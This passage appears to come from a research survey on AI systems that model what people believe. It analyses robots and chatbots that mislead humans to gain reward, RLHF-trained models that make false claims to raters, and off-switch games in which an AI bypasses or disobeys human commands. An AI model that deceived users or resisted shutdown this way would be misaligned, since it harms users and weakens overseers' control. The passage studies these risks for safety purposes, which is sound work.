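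In their example, a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and has to infer whether the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal human chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, but a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially gives a 50 percent probability that the grass is forbidden. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal robot raises this to 67 percent, and a teaching-aware robot raises it to 100 percent. If she was teaching, the literal robot is right but less sure than it could be. If she was just walking, the teaching-aware robot may be certain of something false.

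Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff the two share. Then

U(teaching, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-aware)

The first inequality holds because the teaching-aware robot is the best response to a teaching human. The second holds by definition, since a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Treating a teacher as literal is therefore never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. The same proof works at every deeper level of reasoning. It also gives some support to diminishing returns, because if the payoff has a maximum and both sides always reason at matching levels, the gains from going deeper must eventually shrink to almost nothing.

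They then used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them, and this second group was more likely to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that inverse reinforcement learning can benefit from demonstrations like the second group's, which people intend as communication.

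As the theory predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching-aware robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant. The teaching-aware robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to human demonstrations.

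The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture of people, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, since a teaching-aware robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

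Giving the robot a mixture of the two models didn't help either, even though the mixture predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen using an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions. The nine actions are four times as likely under one model as under the other, but the true goals have a joint probability of only 0.125 under that model, compared with 0.148 under the other. The first model is better at predicting an action that reveals the goal under either model. It does worse on the one ambiguous action, the only action for which the two models lead to different inferences. Shah and colleagues saw something similar with their learned planners.

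These results are a strong argument against assuming that everyone is a skilled teacher, but a weaker one against second-order models in general. A teaching-aware robot infers more from each action, whereas a robot that suspects its owner has stopped watching infers less from her silence. If she is still watching and does not mind the rug, the robot makes some unnecessary detours. Milli and Dragan's proof also does not cover an owner who stops teaching too early, because her behaviour is no better than a literal human's.

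Reading less into feedback also has drawbacks. A robot that explains away every silence would never learn that its owner is indifferent. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, the AI with the belief model scored 0.77 with people who inferred its goal, compared with 0.66 for the AI that modelled only behaviour. With people who did not infer its goal, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the other AI. At these scores, the belief model does better on average only if more than about a third of people infer the AI's goal. Their experiment with real people suggests that enough did in that game, but a designer would have to check this for each new task.

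### Showing a list instead

A much simpler way to correct people's beliefs is to display what the AI has learned. The robot could show its owner that it is 90 percent sure it should avoid the rug and 60 percent sure that cups go on the top shelf. This would avoid the risk of guessing her beliefs wrongly. Anyone in the household could read the display, including the family member who was about to teach the robot again where the mug goes.

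The studies above do not show that a second-order model works better than simply telling people what the AI has learned. Habibian and colleagues compared their questions with other questions, and a screen displaying "I know where to stack the dishes" might have persuaded people to stop teaching just as early. They mention language and augmented reality as other ways for a robot to report what it has learned. The closest comparison is in Callaghan and colleagues' study, where the ordinary learners reported their confidence in one part of the rule at a time. The second-order learner elicited more informative cards than they did, but it did not shorten the sessions. Comparing it with a learner that listed every rule still possible would have been a harder test, and the list would have fitted on the screen, since there were at most 24 rules.

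A list becomes less practical as the AI learns more. A reward function in a neural network may have no short, accurate description. Nobody will read hundreds of entries before each task, so the system has to choose which to show. The most useful entries are those the person is wrong about, and finding them takes at least a rough second-order model. People can also misread a display. A teacher with confirmation bias may see "colour, 60 percent" and conclude that the robot has understood.

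A display also does not determine how the robot should interpret feedback from people who never looked at it, but it can make a viewer's beliefs easier to estimate. If the owner opened the list on Monday and saw that the robot avoids the rug, the robot has good reason to discount her silence on Tuesday. Without the list, it has to guess what she concluded from three detours.

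## How a model of the observer can be used to mislead

A robot that can estimate what its owner believes can also work out what she would do if she believed something else. In the planning version of the requirement, her belief b is part of the state, so the value of an action a includes its effect on that belief:

value of a = r(x, a) + γ × V(x′, b′)

Here x′ is the physical state after the action, and b′ is what she believes after seeing it. V is the reward the robot can still earn from there, which depends on b′ because she acts on her beliefs. If a false belief would lead her to do something that earns the robot more, the action that produces this belief has a higher value. The robot can therefore have a reason to deceive her without being programmed to, as long as r contains no term for whether her belief is true.

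### One plate instead of four

Losey and Sadigh illustrate this with a human and a robot setting a table. They have two turns, and in each turn one of them can carry up to two plates. Each receives a reward of 1 for every plate on the table at the end, whoever carried it. Carrying u plates in a turn reduces the carrier's reward by θu², where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human. The robot knows both values of θ, but the human knows only her own.

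If she knew the robot's cost too, the robot would carry two plates in each turn and she would carry none. The robot's return would be 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and hers would be 4. Other ways to divide the work are also stable, but Losey and Sadigh assume that the human and robot settle on this one whenever both their costs are below 1/3.

The robot earns more if it carries one plate in the first turn and then stops. She carries two plates in the second turn, so the table ends up with three. The robot's return rises to 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while hers falls to 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

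She takes over because of what she infers from seeing the robot carry a single plate. A robot that ignored its influence on her would compare 1 − θ for carrying one plate with 2 − 4θ for carrying two, so it would carry two if θ were below 1/3 and one if θ were between 1/3 and 1. Losey and Sadigh call a human "trusting" if she assumes the robot chooses this way. When she sees the robot carry one plate, she concludes that its cost, θ, is at least 1/3.

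### Trusting and fully rational humans

A fully rational human knows that the robot may be trying to influence her, and she can work out when doing so would increase its reward. The robot gets 4 − 8θ for carrying four plates and 3 − θ for carrying one and leaving two to her. Carrying one is better for the robot whenever θ is above 1/7, so if she sees it carry one plate, she can infer only that θ is between 1/7 and 1.

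Whether this protects her depends on what she expected before the game.

| Her prior for the robot's cost | Her reasoning | Her average estimate | Plates carried (robot, human) | Returns (robot, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1.5 | Trusting | 0.67 | 1, 2 | 2.8, 2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1.5 | Fully rational | 0.57 | 1, 2 | 2.8, 2 |
| Mostly low costs | Trusting | 0.43 | 1, 2 | 2.8, 2 |
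| Mostly low costs | Fully rational | 0.22 | 4, 0 | 2.4, 4 |

With the uniform prior, 78 percent of the costs between 1/7 and 1 are above 1/3, so even a suspicious person has good reason to take over, although doing so is a mistake with this robot. If the person expects low costs, one plate is too little evidence to change her mind, and the robot has to carry all four.

No prior that favours low costs can protect a trusting human, because a single plate makes her rule out every cost below 1/3, including the true one.

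### A pendulum and a table

Losey and Sadigh also tested a misleading strategy on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart that a virtual robot could also push. The robot was meant to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved. In half the trials it always helped, and in the other half it began by unbalancing the pendulum.

When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people spent more of the time controlling the cart (p < 0.001), and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. But they didn't notice that they had misjudged the robot, and felt about as sure that they understood its objective (5.05 compared with 5.45, not a significant difference).

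This study shows that people can be misled in this way. It does not show that a planner would find the strategy, because the researchers wrote the unbalancing rule by hand. They suggest that such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, where machines often help too much.

In one simulation, the human gained as well as the robot. The two pushed a table towards a goal, and each wanted to save effort. A robot that took the human's belief into account when planning first pulled the table the wrong way. The human concluded that the robot cared a lot about its own effort and took over, and both ended up with lower costs than when the robot used either of two simpler strategies. The human had first estimated the robot's effort cost at around 0.1, and the true value was around 5, so raising the estimate was not necessarily misleading. If the simulated human did not learn from the robot's actions,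 pulling the table away was wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than with the simpler strategies.

### Assistants that share the human's goal

The plate-carrying robot misleads its partner to save itself effort. In an assistance game, both players receive the human's reward, so this conflict of interest disappears. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant would then ever hide anything. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information.

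Shared goals remove one reason to hide errors. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log unless the assistant turns logging on, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore shows her its failures, unlike the rating-trained agent in Lang and colleagues' example, which discarded its error messages.

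But Emmons and colleagues find three incentives to interfere that remain even when the goals are identical.

| Purpose | Example | When the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her what only the assistant knows | Removing incompatible versions from a list of software | The assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or it can send her messages freely |
| Finding out what she wants | Making two similar computers look different to see which she picks | She chooses in a way that reveals her preference anyway, or both can send messages freely |
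| Making her decision easier | Showing a summary instead of the full manual | She always makes the best choice with the information she has |

In the software example, only the assistant knows which of the available versions will work with the user's other programs, and it can only hide entries. It leads her to a version that works by hiding the incompatible ones. If she knows that the assistant does this, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, which applies to the assistant's whole policy instead of each action separately.

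The computer example is less innocent. The human strongly prefers either machines built around graphics processors or machines built around ordinary ones, but the assistant doesn't know which. Both available machines are ordinary. If the assistant falsely labels one as a graphics machine, her choice reveals her preference, which the assistant can use when it books machines for her later. She could instead reveal her preference through an agreed code, such as picking machine 1 if she prefers graphics processors, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. Asking her would be simpler, though they point out that asking before every decision would be a burden.

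The incentive to simplify comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose a user is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while the summary tells her only which is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0, and at β = 1 she chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. This lowers her average to 3.86, so the assistant does better to withhold the manual.

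This incentive can arise even when neither of them has private information, and Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β, there is a game in which it arises. But it depends on the Boltzmann formula describing her mistakes correctly. It may not, since a person who reads in the manual that one setting is slightly better may simply pick it.

A designer who gets β wrong can therefore cause a new kind of harm. In another of their games, a human picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the assistant, which can hide products from her, sees the second number for two of them. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, which effectively makes the choice for her and raises her average from 1.00 to about 1.21. But if she reliably picks the highest number she sees, she would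 average 1.33 with nothing hidden. An assistant that mistook her for a random chooser would take away her choice and lower her average to about 1.21.

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain, but their advice is about inference. If the assistant also plans with that low β, it will hide too much.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference makes her less certain, but her probabilities remain right on average. But most users do not know their assistant's policy, and one who takes the computers' labels at face value believes something false.

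### Misleading raters without a model of them

Given these risks, a designer might prefer an agent with no model of the observer. Such an agent could not follow the plate-carrying robot's plan, but training on human ratings can favour misleading behaviour even without such a plan, as Lang and colleagues showed in their theory of deceptive inflation.

In the best-known experiment on real raters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose by 24 points for one version of the story task and 18 for programming.

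Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model was not given the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded.

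Chandna and colleagues re-ran one version of the story task with a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but the newer model or the other changes also mattered.

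They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, since real raters often cannot check everything either. The two results are compatible, because training can reward correct answers when the judge can check them, but rewards answers that sound right when it cannot. But the 24-point increase is not a good estimate of what happens when developers train on full texts.

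In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on approval from simulated users instead of paid raters. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

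In another task, simulated users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. Williams and colleagues had made this easier by including hints in these users' background descriptions that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Nobody had given the chatbot a model of its users, but it learned in training to treat them differently because this earned better ratings.

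In the experiments, the chatbot could also write down its reasoning in private. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. So a system can systematically mislead people without a recognisable intention to do so, and a developer who looks only for such an intention could miss the problem.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

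All the users were simulated, so these results show what training can produce when feedback is exploitable, but not how often real feedback is exploitable. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they are more sceptical about feedback from paid annotators. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many studies in this area need stronger evidence before people base critical safety decisions on them.

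### Ratings given in hindsight

A rater who judges advice as soon as it is given has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome before they judge the advice.

In one experiment, researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. A purchase that failed the requirement was worth −1, no purchase was worth 0, and a suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on the price. When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their ratings while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

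In the hindsight version, a second language model simulated what happened after the decision, and the simulated shopper rated the chatbot after seeing this outcome. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said. The second model could be wrong about the product, but the chatbot could not make it more wrong by exaggerating, so exaggeration no longer raised the chatbot's rating.

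Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

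The participants in the human study were real people, but language models supplied all the ratings used in training. The method also depends on which outcomes raters see. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have known to criticize a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had similarly learned to discourage users from booking. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

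Hindsight feedback changes what the rater knows before she gives a rating, so the learner doesn't need to model her beliefs. For new feedback, it is a useful alternative to interpreting ratings through such a model wherever a developer can observe or simulate the outcome.

### Using beliefs to interpret but not to plan

A designer could try to keep the benefits of a second-order model without this danger by using the model to interpret feedback but not to choose actions.

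Modeling a person's understanding is separate in principle from influencing it. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) first fit a model of how a person's understanding, for example of how a robot arm moves, changes with experience. They then add this model to the robot's planner so that the robot can choose motions that change the person's understanding. In a user study, the arm used this method to teach people to operate it better. A designer could stop after fitting the model, but the planner needs that same model to influence people, so the separation depends on where the designer allows the model to be used.

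Interpretation can itself reduce the incentive to mislead. In Lang and colleagues' software example, discarding the error messages had an apparent value of 10 and a true value of 4, compared with 5 for leaving them in the log. Suppose a learner with a belief model recognises a share c of the failures that the user mistook for successes, and counts each of those as −2 instead of 10. Training then values discarding the messages at

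10 − 6c

This is more than 5 unless c is at least 5/6, so a belief model that catches four out of five hidden failures would still reward the agent for hiding them. Training would also favour the kinds of failure the model is worst at catching, so c might fall over time.

The planner needs its own restriction. One option is to let it predict the owner's actions from her current belief, but treat that belief as fixed whatever the robot does. In the plate-carrying game, suppose she expects the robot's cost to be low and so leaves the carrying to it. The restricted planner predicts that she will carry nothing in the second turn, even if the robot brings only one plate in the first. The robot therefore carries all four plates, which earns it 2.4, rather than one and then two, which earns 3 − 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2.

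Under this restriction, the robot cannot teach through its actions or signal which tool it is about to fetch, as Yu and colleagues' AI did to its partner's benefit. It can still exploit mistakes the owner already makes. For example, if she thinks it is too weak to carry plates, it may plan on her carrying them.

The strict version of the separation also rules out correcting someone, because that means choosing an action for its effect on her belief. A designer could make an exception for messages that the robot selects only for accuracy, as Mirenzi and Admoni's robot selects its examples. Or the designer could let the planner consider her belief but reduce its reward for leaving her with a false one. In the plate-carrying game, misleading her gains the robot 0.4, so any deduction above 0.4 would make four plates the better plan. Both approaches depend on the robot's estimate of what she believes,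 which may be wrong.

The two uses are harder to keep apart when the planner relies on a learned model of people. Suppose a neural network has learned from recordings how people respond to a robot's behaviour. If people in the recordings took over after the robot carried only one plate, the network will predict that response without any variable labelled "belief". A planner that uses these predictions can discover the one-plate strategy even though the designer never gave it access to b.

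A language model may have no separate planner to restrict. A developer can keep a model of the rater in a different network and use it only to correct the training signal, as Lang and Forré propose. But Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned during its own training to exploit differences between users, so the policy may still develop something similar even if the rater model is kept outside it.

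A developer can test the separation by changing only what the observer can see. The robot that planned over its partner's belief would carry four plates if it knew she could not see it, since carrying one would no longer influence her. A robot that treats her belief as fixed would do the same thing whether or not she could see it. But passing this test would not rule out misleading habits learned in training. A chatbot that has learned to always report that a booking succeeded might do so even when the user can see the error.

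## When the AI should defer to a fallible human

A person who misunderstands a robot may tell it to stop when it is doing what she wants. A robot with a second-order model might recognise the mistake, so its designer has to decide whether it should stop anyway.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this problem as a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants the best outcome for her but does not know U. It has three options:

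- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. The outcome is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The outcome is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

This is a small assistance game, so both players receive the same payoff. If the human knows U and always chooses well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so neither can beat waiting, however confident the robot is. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of

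P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0

and

P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

For example, let U be +2 with probability 0.75 and −2 otherwise. Acting yields 1.0 on average, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Waiting yields 0.5 more than acting because the human prevents a loss of 2 in a quarter of cases.

The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were operated at random, the expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of the expected payoffs from acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the larger of the two.

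### Errors and certainty

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields

0.75 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 2 × e = 1.5 − 2e

Waiting yields more than 1.0 only if her error rate is below 25 percent. In the Boltzmann model, she errs with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β)), because the right choice is always worth 2 more than the wrong one. Waiting is therefore better if β is above about 0.55. At β = 1, she errs 12 percent of the time, and waiting yields 1.26.

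Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is

σ² × average slope of π − |μ| × P(correction)

where π is the probability that she allows an action, as a function of its value. A correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her choices respond strongly to the action's value. The second is what her corrections would cost if they were random.

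With a perfect human and the example's mean of 1 and variance of 3, the advantage of waiting is 0.58 − 0.28 = 0.30. Halving the robot's standard deviation reduces it to about 0.05. A robot that is certain the action is worth 2 gets only 2(1 − e) from waiting, so any chance of human error makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting without waiting is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

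A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies would have a stronger reason to wait, but it would be less useful because it needs good estimates to decide which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced the average payoff more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

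Later papers change the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models several kinds of bounded rationality and again finds that an AI system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

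### A human who thinks the AI is hostile

Random error is only one way the human can be wrong. To extend the published game, suppose the human is otherwise perfect but, with probability q, wrongly thinks the robot is hostile and always stops it. Waiting then yields 1.5(1 − q), which is more than 1.0 only if q is below one third. If she also makes random errors 10 percent of the time when she is not suspicious, the limit on q falls to 23 percent.

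The same threshold appears when the robot interprets a command to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was bad is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75q)

This is 100 percent if she never holds the false belief, 50 percent if q is one third, and 40 percent if q is 0.5. In the last case, the robot would expect to gain 0.4 by ignoring the command. A second-order model can therefore both help a robot understand her and give it a reason to disobey her.

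If the human trusts the robot too much and allows everything with probability t, waiting yields 1.5 − 0.5t, which never falls below 1.0. The robot still has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch protects her less.

Correcting her belief can also restore the robot's reason to wait. If q is 0.4, waiting yields an average payoff of 0.9, while acting yields 1.0. If an honest explanation lowered q to 0.1, waiting would yield 1.35. A robot that shares her goal has no reason to go further and make her trust it blindly, because the average payoff would then fall to 1.0.

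These numbers apply only if her suspicion is unrelated to whether the action is good. If she is usually suspicious because the action is bad, a command to stop is stronger evidence against it. The robot must also know q, or at least whether it is above or below the threshold. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game is sure to shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it. One is that the human requests shutdown only when it is needed, which a person with a false belief about the robot can violate. Another is that the agent knows what the human has observed.

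### Following orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its own estimate of her goals as by obeying every order, and does better unless she always gives the best order. As it learns her goals, it comes to obey only the optimal orders.

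Suppose an owner tells her robot where to put each of 100 bowls. Each bowl is worth 1 more to her on the top shelf, but with β = 1 she orders the top shelf only about 73 times. An obedient robot therefore puts about 27 bowls in the wrong place, while one that has learned her preference puts all 100 on the top shelf.

Suppose instead that those 27 bowls are heavy and belong on the bottom shelf, but the robot's reward function has no term for weight. The robot receives the same orders and again treats 27 of them as slips. This time it puts 27 bowls in the wrong place, while the obedient robot makes no mistakes.

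In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features instead of too few. Hadfield-Menell adds in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences keeps making mistakes no matter how long it learns.

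A wrong β does not change the actions of a robot that picks the reward parameters that best fit the orders, but it can change those of a robot that also uses a prior. Within their model, Milli and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler method, without a prior, to the theoretically optimal one. The simpler method also makes the robot follow its first order whenever that order is the best choice under at least one possible reward function.

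They use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can explain each order, taken alone, as the best choice. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, so it obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

### Human models learned from data

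A designer can also try to improve the human model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps people build houses in a game based on *Minecraft*. Only the person can see the house plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the house and the person's next action, then searches through possible futures to choose its own action.

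To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. They compared eight models of human behavior, including some that learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The table compares three of these models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
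|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model based on Boltzmann rationality built much faster than people and predicted their actions very badly. The imitation model predicted those actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning were almost as accurate, built at a realistic speed, and generally produced the best assistants.

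With the combined model as its partner, the assistant cut the number of building actions the simulated human needed from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and a person removed one block, the assistant removed the other excess blocks, so it used the correction to revise its estimate of the goal.

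This is good evidence that assistance games can work with realistic human models, but it does not show when an AI should defer. The game has no off switch, and a misplaced block does little damage. The researchers also knew each person's goal when they fitted the human model, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments with known rewards. The human model may pick up habits from a person's earlier actions, but it has no separate variable for what that person thinks the assistant's goal is.

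In one of their less successful variants, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made learning easier. But an assistant rewarded this way can lose its reason to leave the human in charge. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could act instead.

They propose using the same approach for language models, with another language model playing a user who has a task in mind. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up such conversations. The assistant plans with an internal model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulated user. This makes the test more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model, although a language model still plays the user.

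*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns to write text only up to a point where the programmer has a real decision to make, so that her next action has more influence over the result. The assistant pursues this objective instead of estimating her reward function, and it doesn't have to judge how well she will decide before leaving her the choice.

### When each side knows something the other does not

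An AI may not defer to a human even if it models her accurately. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that may delete some files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

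| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under this plan, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though it shares her goal and she is perfectly rational.

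Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the full number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less if it still cannot tell her everything.

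Part of the explanation is that the human can learn from being asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case in which an AI asks only when its plan might be harmful. The human can infer from the question that she should stop the plan. If the AI also asked when the plan was good, she could not tell the two situations apart and might stop a good plan. The extra questions would also take time. Such losses matter in the original game too, because the robot there gains only 0.5 from waiting for a perfect human. If the loss from taking up her attention were greater than that, the robot would do better to act.

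The human can learn this much from a question only if she knows when the AI asks, so the plan can depend on what she believes about the AI. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to interfere with what she sees. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a similar weakness in a task where a person uses her actions as a code for what she has learned. The pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets the code differently.

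### When the AI itself is faulty

If the AI's model is correct, then in all these games it disobeys or bypasses the human only when doing so raises the expected payoff. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such conditional obedience is desirable. Milli and colleagues argue that it is, while Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that it is a flaw because an off switch matters most when something in the AI has gone wrong.

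In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky path is therefore worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It values the risky path at 2 or 54, so it takes that path whatever the human orders. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other games, the average payoff is

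0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch on the risky path does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot may be uncertain about θ, but it calculates that carrying on is worth more than 0 for both possible values. Its uncertainty does not cover the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe path and stop any robot that takes the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coded rule may take a detour around the place where she can stop it.

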